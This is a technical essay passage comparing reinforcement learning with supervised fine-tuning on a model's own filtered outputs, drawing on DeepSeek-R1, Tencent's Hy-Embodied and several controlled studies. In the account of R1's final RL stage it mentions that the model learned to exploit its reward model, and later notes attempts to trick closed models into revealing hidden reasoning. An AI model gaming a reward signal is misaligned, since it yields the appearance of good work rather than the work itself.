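The Chinese company DeepSeek describes the best-documented pipeline of this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The pipeline's first model, R1-Zero, came from running GRPO on a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any SFT. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The reward depended only on the final answer and the format. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

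DeepSeek then built R1 from the same pretrained model in four stages.

1. **Cold start.** R1-Zero attempted thousands of reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept the attempts that were correct and readable. An existing chat model, DeepSeek-V3, cleaned up the text and translated it into the language of the question. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model imitated their examples at scale. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the result. The company gives the size of this dataset as thousands of examples, while Lambert puts it at more than 100,000.
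2. **First RL stage.** DeepSeek ran GRPO on the fine-tuned model, with an extra reward for reasoning in a single language.
3. **Rejection sampling and retraining.** The model from stage 2 made several attempts at each of a larger set of problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, discarded those with mixed languages or long paragraphs, and ended up with about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, mostly from the older model's training data. Then it went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned that on the whole set.
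4. **Final RL stage.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the reward model.

DeepSeek published scores for the model at each point and labeled the three intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. GPQA Diamond is a subset of the graduate-level science questions, Codeforces is a programming competition site, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge how often a model's answers beat reference answers.

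| Model | How DeepSeek made it | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model + RL | 77.9 | 75.8 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Base model + SFT on cold-start data | 59.0 | 66.1 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 + RL | 74.0 | 70.7 | 1687 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Base model + SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Dev3 + RL | 79.8 | 71.5 | 2029 | 87.6 |

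Dev3 is good evidence for the data-generation view. It was trained without RL, yet it matched or slightly beat Dev2, the RL-trained model that wrote its reasoning examples, on all four tests. The gap of about four points on AIME 2024 amounts to little more than one of the test's 30 problems. Dev3 did worse on some other tests, such as C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, where the score fell from 91.9% to 86.4%. The comparison is also imperfect because Dev3 learned from the 200,000 general examples and from problems that the first RL stage had left out. Still, a base model of the same size gained nearly all of the reasoning ability through SFT alone.

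Copying worked much less well in the cold start. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. The finished R1 still scored four points below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and nine below on CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition. Training R1 to write more readably may explain part of these gaps. In a separate test on a smaller model, DeepSeek found that the reward for sticking to one language slightly lowered coding scores.

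The last RL stage added a good deal to what SFT had achieved. R1's Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, compared with 59 in the retraining step before it, although DeepSeek calls the gains in code and mathematics marginal. The biggest change was on AlpacaEval, which measures much the same thing that the reward model rewarded.

DeepSeek also reported the compute used at each stage. The R1-Zero RL run, whose model did not become the product, took 101,000 GPU hours, creating the SFT datasets took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 an hour, the total was about $294,000, not counting the pretraining of the base model. Sampling and filtering the data accounted for about 3% of that cost, and the R1-Zero run for about 69%.

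### Distilling into a small model against running RL on it

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It applied no RL to these models. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could match a distilled one without learning from a teacher. It ran the kind of RL used for R1-Zero directly on Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The table compares the resulting model with the distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B. LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming problems.

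| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after SFT on R1's data | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Distillation scored higher than RL on every test, and by more than 25 points on AIME. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's conclusion, from the first version of its report, that RL on small models "may not even achieve the performance of distillation".

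The two methods had very different data, so this result doesn't prove that SFT on good data beats RL, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The RL run could learn only from what a 32-billion-parameter model produced, while the distilled model learned from the successes of a 671-billion-parameter model that had itself been through RL. A fair test of the substitution claim would give both methods the same attempts. The practical lesson of DeepSeek's experiment is that a developer with a small model and access to a strong reasoning model should start by training the small model on the strong model's outputs. Adding RL afterward may still be worthwhile, since DeepSeek expects it to improve the distilled models substantially.

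### Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0: keeping the data and discarding the weights

Other developers soon adopted R1's pattern. According to Lambert, the larger models in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family were trained in much the same way. The pipeline for Tencent's robot model, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, from July 2026, is one of the most explicit recent versions. The model has about 30 billion parameters, with about 3 billion active for any one token.

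Tencent starts from a pretrained checkpoint and runs SFT on a broad mixture of tasks, including a few tens of thousands of worked examples of reasoning, enough to teach the format. Tencent then applies GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt. Many of the tasks allow partial credit. For instance, if the model has to point at a cup handle, the reward shrinks the further its point is from the right one. Tencent keeps refreshing the prompts so that they stay near the limit of what the model can do.

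The trained model then makes four attempts at each query from a large pool of questions that previously had only short answers. Tencent filters the attempts in three ways:

- The answer must score above a threshold on the same reward that the RL stage used.
- A language model grades the reasoning and rejects attempts that repeat themselves, take shortcuts or ignore the image.
- Queries on which the attempts agree get preference, since agreement suggests that the model didn't reach the answer by luck.

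About one million examples are left. Tencent fine-tunes the original pretrained checkpoint on these and the remaining short-answer data, and does not use the RL-trained weights again.

The agreement filter selects almost the opposite kind of problem from GRPO. If the model solves a query 90% of the time, all four attempts are correct in about 66% of cases, compared with 0.4% for a query it solves 25% of the time. The filter favours these all-correct groups, which provide no training signal for GRPO. The dataset therefore consists mostly of tasks the model can do reliably, even though the RL stage trains it on harder tasks.

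Tencent gives several reasons for retraining from scratch. Using RL to extend reasoning to many tasks takes a lot of compute, whereas sampling four attempts per query takes fairly little. The attempts made during RL mix sound reasoning with spurious reasoning, so they would make poor training examples without filtering. By the end of RL, the model produces a narrow range of outputs, and continuing from its weights would preserve that narrow range. Retraining from scratch also lets the new model learn long reasoning and quick direct answers together.

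These are plausible reasons, but Tencent reports no experiment that compares restarting with continuing from the RL weights. The nearest evidence comes from ReST-EM, where Singh and colleagues compared fine-tuning the original model in every round with fine-tuning the latest one. The two models did about equally well on the kind of programming problems they were trained on, but the restarted model did substantially better on a different programming test. That supports the worry about narrowness, although the discarded weights were trained with SFT rather than a policy gradient.

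Tencent then makes two copies of the retrained model and runs RL on each. It trains one on tasks such as pointing and estimating depth, which have graded rewards and favour short, precise answers. It trains the other on tasks such as multiple choice and planning, which have right-or-wrong rewards and favour longer reasoning. Tencent merges the parameters of the two copies into the released model, so it keeps the weights from this second RL stage, although it discarded those from the first.

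### Training specialists and combining them

In 2026, many developers did what Tencent did in its last step, but on a larger scale. As *Open-MOPD* (2026) explains, RL in a single field such as mathematics or software engineering can produce a strong specialist, but a company usually wants to release one model that is good at all of them. It can train on all the fields at once, but the result can depend heavily on how they are mixed. In Nemotron-Cascade, Nvidia gives each field its own RL stage, with its own data and settings.

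The alternative is to train the specialists separately and combine them afterwards. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert names DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as models that came from several expert teachers. He points out that this suits a growing organisation because each group can work on its own expert.

The usual method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the attempts and a specialist supplies the target probabilities for each token. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists this way, with each attempt sent to the specialist responsible for that kind of task. This training used no reward. The developers accepted that this gave up the chance to surpass the specialists, because they aimed only to match them.

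Students can come very close to that aim. In *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), one student recovered 97.0% of the average gain of six specialists in tasks that combine images and text, and it outperformed one of them. The best earlier method recovered 79.8%. The student started from the specialists' merged weights, then practised on queries that a specialist could solve but it couldn't. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) uses a similar two-step method with five specialists that share a base model, each of which finished its training with RL in its own field.

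Merging weights can also be the whole method. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) describes it in terms of the change that training made to each specialist. If $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_i$ is specialist $i$, the change is $\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0$, and the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_0 + \mathcal{F}(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N),$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is some rule for combining the changes, such as a weighted sum. The method needs no further training. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) improves on simple merging by letting each specialist answer problems in its own field and recording how each layer of the network responds to the correct answers. It then solves one set of linear equations per layer. RL changes the weights so little, the paper notes, that rounding them to the usual 16-bit format distorts the merged update.

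Not all of these pipelines support the data-generation view. Hy-Embodied's retraining step does, because the dataset is all that remains of the first RL model. On-policy distillation leaves no such dataset. The student's attempts keep changing, so the specialists must remain available throughout training to judge them. Solar's developers kept all twelve specialists in memory and loaded each one onto the processors when it was needed. Weight merging doesn't fit the view either, because the developer keeps the RL update itself.

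### Could the model before RL have written the same data?

Dev3 and Hy-Embodied show that a dataset can outlast the policy that generated it, but in both cases an RL update had first improved that policy. The substitution claim also requires that the model before RL could have produced equally good data, given enough attempts and a verifier.

The compute required wouldn't by itself rule out generating the data with the base model. R1-Zero's base model got 15.6% of AIME attempts right and R1-Zero got 77.9%, so the base model would need about five times as many attempts for each correct solution. If creating the data then took 25,000 GPU hours instead of 5,000, that would still be a quarter of the GPU hours used for the R1-Zero run. This estimate is rough because the base model's correct solutions would come disproportionately from easy problems, but its attempts are also shorter and so take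 less compute.

The more serious difficulty is that RL changed what a correct solution looked like. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" in R1-Zero's output and found that they became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, and its use rose sharply only after step 8,000. Filtering the base model's attempts for correctness would have produced mostly short solutions that didn't recheck the work, whereas Dev3 learned from solutions that did. Repeated rounds of RFT might have gradually produced the same habit, since each round would favour attempts in which the model caught its own mistakes. Testing this requires controlled experiments with RFT and GRPO.

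Some developers generate data without RL to prepare a model for RL. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model to solve grade-school problems using different strategies, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into parts. They sampled 128 attempts for each question and strategy, discarded the wrong ones, and kept the one that best followed the strategy. They then fine-tuned the model on up to 64 different solutions per question and ran GRPO on it.

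Before GRPO, the new data barely seemed to help. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 11.1% for the original model, 11.5% after fine-tuning on 64 solutions per question, and 13.0% after STaR. After GRPO, the models that had been trained on many strategies did better than those that had gone through STaR first or had started RL directly. On AIME 2024, their pass@64 was 5.7 points higher than with RL alone. RRV and colleagues argue that RL can improve a model more if the model has several plausible ways to continue, because when RL makes one approach less likely, the probability moves mainly to the others. If that is right, developers who plan to use RL can't judge a dataset by the results of SFT alone.

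The R1 and Hy-Embodied pipelines both end with RL, which suggests that their developers expected it to add something that more copying wouldn't. R1's Codeforces score supports that expectation. Solar Open 2's developers instead used RL to train specialist models and distillation to combine them.

### What closed developers do

Much less is known about the companies that don't release their models' weights. Gwern has suggested that OpenAI built o1 largely to create training data for its successors, but this remains a guess. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a commercial model's weights come straight from an RL run or from SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model. They also don't know how much text from RL-trained models these companies use in pretraining.

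There is some indirect evidence that the outputs are valuable. Lambert notes that closed services stopped returning their models' full reasoning, which others could easily train on. People who want such data now turn more often to open models, or try to trick closed ones into revealing their reasoning. Companies may hide the reasoning to avoid being copied, but they may also hide it because it is confusing or embarrassing. Lambert also points out that the leading laboratory has no stronger model to copy, which agrees with Byrnes's argument that somebody has to run RL first.

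Model outputs can also end up in training data unintentionally. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it found that some of the web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The base model may have learned from them indirectly. When RL later improves such a model, some of the ability it brings out may have come from another company's training.

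## Does RL still do better when supervised training gets the same data?

RL does clearly better when the supervised method gets a single batch of attempts from the base model, but most of the lead disappears when the supervised method gets fresh attempts throughout training, as RL does. The comparisons also differ in their tasks, prompts and use of failed attempts, so the cause of the lead isn't yet clear.

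### A single batch from the base model

Chaudhry ran the most tightly controlled comparison of GRPO and RFT. The task comes from *Learning from Less* (2026), for which Bauer, Walshe and colleagues wrote a program that generates counting problems. A simple problem is to count the integers from 1 to 100 that are both even and divisible by 3 (the answer is 16). Harder ones chain several steps, such as squaring the numbers or reversing their digits.

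The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters. Chaudhry sampled eight attempts at each problem and called it easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard otherwise. This gave three training sets:

- **Easy:** 100 easy problems.
- **Mixed:** 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard problems.
- **Curated:** the 73 mixed problems on which the base model had both succeeded and failed.

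For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 attempts per problem from the base model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for four or eight passes. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight attempts at each of eight problems and one model update. On the easy and mixed sets, both methods therefore sampled 19,200 attempts. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of extra ones.

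Chaudhry tuned only RFT, so that if GRPO did better, a badly tuned baseline couldn't be the reason. RFT got 27 tuning runs, nine for each set, while GRPO used a single recipe taken mostly from Bauer and colleagues. Chaudhry then ran each method with three random seeds on each set.

The rule for counting a difference was also fixed before training. A difference had to exceed twice the variation between seeds on 300 test problems, and be in the same direction on 200 harder problems with more steps and wider ranges than any in training.

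| Training set | RFT (%) | GRPO (%) | GRPO's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 6.7 to 15.1 |
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 4.8 to 12.1 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 to 13.7 |

All three leads passed the test, though Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons after seeing the results. The base model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely changed its accuracy.

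These scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. RFT did help when the model picked tokens at random, as it does during training, raising accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, compared with 70% to 77% for GRPO. But a control run of GRPO that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. RFT may therefore have taught the model little more than to finish and state an answer.

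The same control scored only 63.7% under greedy decoding, so formatting can't explain GRPO's lead there. It could explain the results on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems, where the control scored 93.2% and the GRPO models about 93%.

The length limit affects these comparisons, mostly to GRPO's disadvantage. Chaudhry gave zero to any answer that reached 4,352 tokens, and GRPO-trained models wrote longer answers. After training on the mixed set, GRPO-trained models hit the limit on 8.7% of test problems and RFT-trained models on 2.0%. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right and every cut-off GRPO answer wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

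Between 20% and 55% of GRPO's answers to the harder problems hit the limit, depending on the run, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results. Chaudhry later doubled the limit at test time for the models trained on curated problems, and GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the ordinary test and 11.5 on the harder problems. Some of that lead may come from GRPO's longer reasoning, which RFT had little chance to teach because it trained on the base model's shorter solutions.

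### What could explain the 10.9 points

On the curated set, GRPO differed from RFT in at least five ways. It learned from failed attempts, scored each attempt relative to the others in its group, and drew new attempts 300 times. It also used more attempts (19,200 against 14,016) and a learning rate five times as high.

The last two probably matter least. GRPO still led by eight or nine points on the easy and mixed sets, where the number of attempts was equal and tuning had picked the same learning rate for RFT that GRPO used.

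Chaudhry tested part of the effect of fresh attempts by running RFT on the curated set in three rounds, each sampling from the latest model. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. With randomly picked tokens, it closed 7.3 of 25.1 points, almost the same share. The estimate is shaky because re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could move its test score by up to 2.3 points, and because the three-round version trained for more steps. The remaining 7.7 points combine the effects of failures, relative scoring and 300 refreshes instead of three.

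Another possible cause is the makeup of RFT's training data. RFT kept every correct attempt, so most of its examples came from problems that were easy for the base model. In the mixed set, the 34 hard problems produced only 595 of 7,961 examples, or 7.5%. GRPO makes eight attempts at every problem it draws, so about a third of its attempts were on hard ones.

That matters because GRPO gained most on hard problems. The base model solved 29% of the hard test problems, the RFT models solved between 23% and 30%, and the GRPO models trained on the mixed set solved 58%. A cap on examples per problem, like the one Singh and colleagues used, might have narrowed the gap, but Chaudhry didn't test this and lists it as a limitation.

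### RFT with fresh attempts at every iteration

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave the supervised method a much better chance of matching RL. Its version of RFT, called RAFT, samples from the current model at every iteration. In each iteration, the model made four attempts at each of 1,024 mathematics problems, drawn from a set of about 860,000. The paper also tested RAFT++, which still trains only on correct attempts but uses GRPO's probability ratio and clipping to limit how far each batch can move the model.

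The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, after Xiong and colleagues had tuned every method.

| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE without a baseline | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT achieved 88% of GRPO's gain on the Qwen model and 84% on the Llama model, while RAFT++ achieved 99% and 95%. The table gives one result per method and doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. Samineni and colleagues also found that filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples performed close to GRPO.

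Part of every method's gain here may come from learning to present an answer, as it did in Chaudhry's control, and that would inflate RAFT's percentages. But the difference from Chaudhry's result is too large for this to be the main explanation. Chaudhry's single-batch RFT achieved only about a third of GRPO's gain on the mixed set when tokens were picked randomly, which is also how Xiong and colleagues measured accuracy.

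Whether RAFT++ counts as supervised learning depends partly on the definition, since its ratio and clipping come from RL. Plain RAFT fits the term better, and it trailed GRPO by four points on the Qwen model. Xiong and colleagues closed almost all of that gap by adding the ratio and clipping, while still training only on successful attempts.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed around iteration 100 and GRPO overtook it. By then the model trained with RAFT++ had lost much of its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, so it was trying fewer new approaches. On the Llama model, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which kept the outputs more varied and improved the later part of training. A small change to the update can therefore provide some of the benefit of training on failures.

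### Does GRPO win by choosing its prompts?

Several researchers think much of GRPO's success comes from implicitly filtering out prompts where every attempt gets the same reward. If they are right, supervised learning should match GRPO's performance when it uses the same prompts.

Xiong and colleagues tested filtering prompts in REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for correct attempts and −1 for wrong ones. Without a baseline, training on a prompt that the model always fails lowers the probability of every attempt and gives the model no correct attempt to reinforce. Removing such prompts gave the largest improvement of any change they tried. Removing only the prompts with all-correct attempts did little, and so did dividing the rewards by their standard deviation. They concluded that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it discards the all-wrong prompts.

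One of their own results doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt also discards all-wrong prompts, because every attempt at them gets a weight of zero. Yet that variant didn't improve the reward and made training less stable. The filter clearly helps a version of REINFORCE that has no baseline, but it may not be the whole reason for GRPO's lead.

Chaudhry predicted that curating the prompts would close most of RFT's gap with GRPO, but in the test RFT scored 2.7 points lower on the curated set than on the full mixed set. That difference is close to the variation between machines, so although curation didn't help, it may not have hurt either.

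The mix of problems may explain this. Curation removed 20 hard problems that the base model had failed all eight times, and seven easy ones that it had solved every time. RFT trains only on successes, so it was already getting few examples from the 20 hard problems. Most of the 1,308 removed examples probably came from the seven easy ones. Another 26 easy problems stayed in the set, so the data still leaned heavily towards problems the model could already solve.

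Curation made no detectable difference to GRPO either, as expected if GRPO filters implicitly. GRPO also keeps changing its selection as the model improves, which a list of prompts fixed before training can't do. On the mixed set, the share of groups in which all eight attempts got the same reward rose from under 30% in the first 25 steps to more than 60% in the last 25.

*Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports that across three sizes of Qwen3 model, the share of discarded groups that were all correct rose with model size. For strong models, the filter may therefore help mainly by removing easy problems from training, which RFT without a cap does not do.

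But filtering after making the attempts is wasteful. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups of attempts that all get the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. In most of the settings tested in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), DAPO needed more attempts than plain GRPO to reach the same accuracy. The paper's method makes a few trial attempts at each prompt before deciding whether to make the rest. With a budget of 64 or 128 attempts per prompt, GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many attempts as this method.

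### Filtering by difficulty in vision-language models

The best evidence for the filtering explanation comes from models that take images as well as text. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained two such models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, to name objects in photographs and to locate objects from descriptions. They tested the models on unfamiliar material, such as drawings of the same objects. Earlier studies had found that RL-trained models perform better than SFT-trained ones on this kind of material.

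Lu and colleagues sorted the training examples into easy, medium and hard by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right, and ran SFT separately on equal numbers from each group. Training on hard examples raised the larger model's accuracy by 7.1 points on ordinary photographs but lowered it by 14.1 on the artistic images. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by about as much on photographs and by 1.4 points on the artistic images.

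They then compared GRPO with SFT on filtered data. The table gives the average over four tests on unfamiliar material.

| Training | 3B model (%) | 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on all examples | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| GRPO on all examples | 58.3 | 59.5 |
| SFT on medium examples | 59.0 | 60.4 |
| SFT on easy and medium examples | 59.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper prints 62.1 for the last entry, but the four scores it lists average 61.1.) Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to overtake GRPO, and on the photographs the whole procedure took about a fifth of the time.

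This doesn't contradict Chaudhry, because "hard" examples mean different things in the two experiments. Lu and colleagues ran SFT on correct labels supplied by people, so a hard example trains the model towards an answer it had never produced. SFT makes the largest updates on text to which the model assigns low probability, and Lu and colleagues measured the largest updates on these hard examples. Filtering by difficulty therefore fixes a weakness of SFT on answers the model didn't write. RFT doesn't have this weakness because the model wrote all of its training examples.

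Lu and colleagues also ran a comparison closer to Chaudhry's, on reasoning problems with images. RFT on the model's own correct solutions averaged 47.6% with the smaller model and 53.2% with the larger, while GRPO averaged 48.1% and 53.1%. The two methods scored about the same, but the paper gives no scores for the models before this training, so neither method may have improved them much.

### Is mixed difficulty only good for RL?

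Chaudhry's study began from a finding by Bauer and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3-4B model with GRPO and found that 100 counting problems of mixed difficulty worked as well as 500 easy ones. Both sets raised accuracy from 31.3% to 44.2%. Because they used only GRPO, Bauer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the benefit of mixed difficulty came from the RL update or would appear under any training method.

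In Chaudhry's experiments, training on the mixed set beat training on the easy set by 3.7 points with RFT and by 4.4 with GRPO, although the GRPO difference failed the preregistered test because results on the easy set varied so much between runs. Varied problems therefore seem to help with both methods.

But the effect isn't universal. When Bauer and colleagues increased the mixed set to 500 problems without training for longer, accuracy dropped to 35.5%. On problems about graphs (networks of points and links), the easy set did better at every size. The harder graphs needed longer answers, and the model often ran out of tokens before finishing. Bauer and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

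### What failed attempts contribute

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the RL update by training one copy of a model only to repeat its correct attempts and another only to avoid its wrong ones. Both copies kept sampling new attempts as they changed, so the first copy's training was close to RFT with constantly refreshed data.

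The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on 7,500 competition problems. In the last row, successes had a tenth of the weight of failures.

| Training on | MATH, pass@1 (%) | MATH, pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
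| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with less weight on successes | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model can improve without being shown a correct answer. The probabilities of its possible answers add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely has to make right ones more likely. The baseline canceled out for the same reason. On average, the updates from successes and from failures are identical.

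The results differ because a real batch contains only a few attempts. Suppose a model always solves a problem and has two equally good ways to solve it. If five of eight attempts use the first way, training on successes makes that way more likely. The next batch will probably contain more of it, and nothing in the objective corrects the shift. Over time the model can lose the second way by chance alone. Training on failures would not change the model here, because there are no failures, and neither would GRPO, because all the rewards are equal.

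This fits what Zhu and colleagues measured. Entropy dropped quickly when they trained on successes alone, stayed near the base model's level when they trained on failures alone, and was in between with GRPO. They add that when a wrong token becomes less likely, most of the freed probability goes to the alternatives that were already likely. Training on failures therefore helps most when one of those alternatives is good.

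They saw this in tests on Qwen3-4B, which has a separate mode for long reasoning that scores 94.5% on MATH. They trained the model with that mode switched off. Training on failures brought it to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%. Training on successes gave no improvement, because repeating the model's usual answers didn't bring out the ability it already had.

However, the experiments used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics before RL. Performance fell after several hundred steps of training on failures alone, so some weight on successes seems necessary. The kind of failure may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites work by Hamdan and Yuret (2025) in which wrong answers that were nearly right taught a model much more than random wrong ones.

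When models had a single attempt at each problem, training on failures as well as successes made little difference. GRPO scored 2.2 points higher than training on successes alone on MATH and 1.3 points lower on AIME 2025. If failures matter as little in Chaudhry's setting, they can't explain most of a gap of eight to eleven points. But Chaudhry's model practised on at most 100 problems, and losing variety could hurt more with so few problems than with thousands.

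### A larger model, and a case where RL fails

Few studies have compared the methods on larger models. The AllSpark team made a similar comparison in *ROSS* (2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion parameters. They took the final model from an RL run and compared continuing RL with running SFT on the successful attempts from that run.

| Training after the first RL run | Mathematics average (%) | Code average (%) |
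|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 42.1 |
| More RL | 75.4 | 42.3 |
| SFT on all successful attempts | 76.0 | 40.8 |
| SFT on selected parts of successful attempts | 77.0 | 44.2 |

SFT on whole attempts did slightly better than further RL in mathematics and worse in code. Selective SFT did best in both. For this version, another language model, GLM-5.2, marked the parts of each successful attempt that were worth learning, so that the model being trained didn't learn to repeat mistakes it had later corrected.

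This supports Millidge's suspicion that SFT suffers from copying irrelevant parts of a solution. But it doesn't clearly show that SFT is better than RL, because GLM-5.2's judgements gave SFT information that the RL run didn't have. The starting model had also already been through RL, and another round added almost nothing. The experiment shows that old attempts can still be useful after RL stalls, but not that SFT could have replaced the first round of RL.

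Policy gradients can also do much worse than SFT. In *HexIt* (2026), a small model learned to cut solid shapes into six-sided blocks. Fine-tuning on its own successful attempts improved it, while every policy-gradient method tested made it worse. But the comparison called for 1,000 optimiser steps on each batch of 1,024 attempts, and the paper didn't tune the policy-gradient settings for that. SFT can tolerate that much reuse. GRPO collapsed without a safeguard against moving too far from the old policy, and with the safeguard, each round stopped after 20 steps. Chaudhry's GRPO made only one update per batch, which suits GRPO far better. Matching the number of steps can therefore favour SFT as much as matching the number of attempts favours policy gradients.

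### How the results fit together

The next table lists the main comparisons by how often the supervised method got new attempts. The leads are in percentage points, and each study used its own tests, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Comparison with GRPO | New attempts | Training problems | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhry, RFT | Once | 73 to 100 | 8.4 to 10.9 |
| Chaudhry, three rounds of RFT | Three times | 73 | 7.7 |
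| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT | Every iteration | About 860,000 | 4.0 (Qwen), 2.5 (Llama) |
| Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ | Every iteration | About 860,000 | 0.2 (Qwen), 0.8 (Llama) |
| Zhu and colleagues, successes only | Every iteration | 7,500 | 2.2 (MATH), −1.3 (AIME 2025) |

RL's lead shrinks as the attempts get fresher, which suggests that much of its advantage over simple RFT comes from continually drawing new data. But the number of problems changes too, and that could also produce the pattern in the table. A model that makes four passes over thousands of solutions to the same 100 problems can memorize their wording, while one that draws from 860,000 problems rarely sees the same problem twice.

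Chaudhry makes the same point about the conflict with Xiong and colleagues. The study's results show that one batch from the base model wasn't enough. But no version of RFT in the study refreshed its data at every step, so the results don't show whether RFT with constant refreshing would have matched GRPO.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Chaudhry's setup could settle much of this if someone changed one thing at a time. On the mixed set, with 19,200 attempts for every version, the sequence would be:

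1. Run RFT as Chaudhry did, on every correct attempt from one batch.
2. Use the same batch, but keep the same number of correct attempts per problem wherever possible.
3. Draw new attempts at each of 300 steps and train only on the correct ones, with each problem weighted as in version 2.
4. Add the failed attempts with a fixed negative weight.
5. Score each attempt relative to its group, which turns the method into GRPO.

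A jump at version 2 would mean that too many easy examples had been holding RFT back, and a jump at version 3 would suggest that fresh attempts made the difference. Either result would support the data-generation view, at least for a developer willing to keep sampling. A jump at version 4 would show that failures matter, and a jump at version 5 would show that relative scoring matters. The changes may interact, so it would also help to start from GRPO and remove each one in turn.

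The learning rate would need to be tuned for each version, because adding failures changes the size of the updates. The length limit should also be high enough that few answers reach it. If repeated runs of a version typically differ by about two points, ten seeds per version would bring the standard error of each comparison to about one point. Going by Chaudhry's training times, the five versions would take around 320 GPU-hours before tuning and evaluation, compared with 253 for Chaudhry's whole study.

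Repeating versions 3 and 4 with 64 attempts per problem instead of eight would show whether failures help only by reducing noise. If so, their benefit should shrink as the number of attempts per problem grows. Repeating versions 1 and 3 with thousands of problems would show whether fresh attempts still matter when the model has too many problems to memorise.

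## Why does it matter that the model learns from its own attempts?

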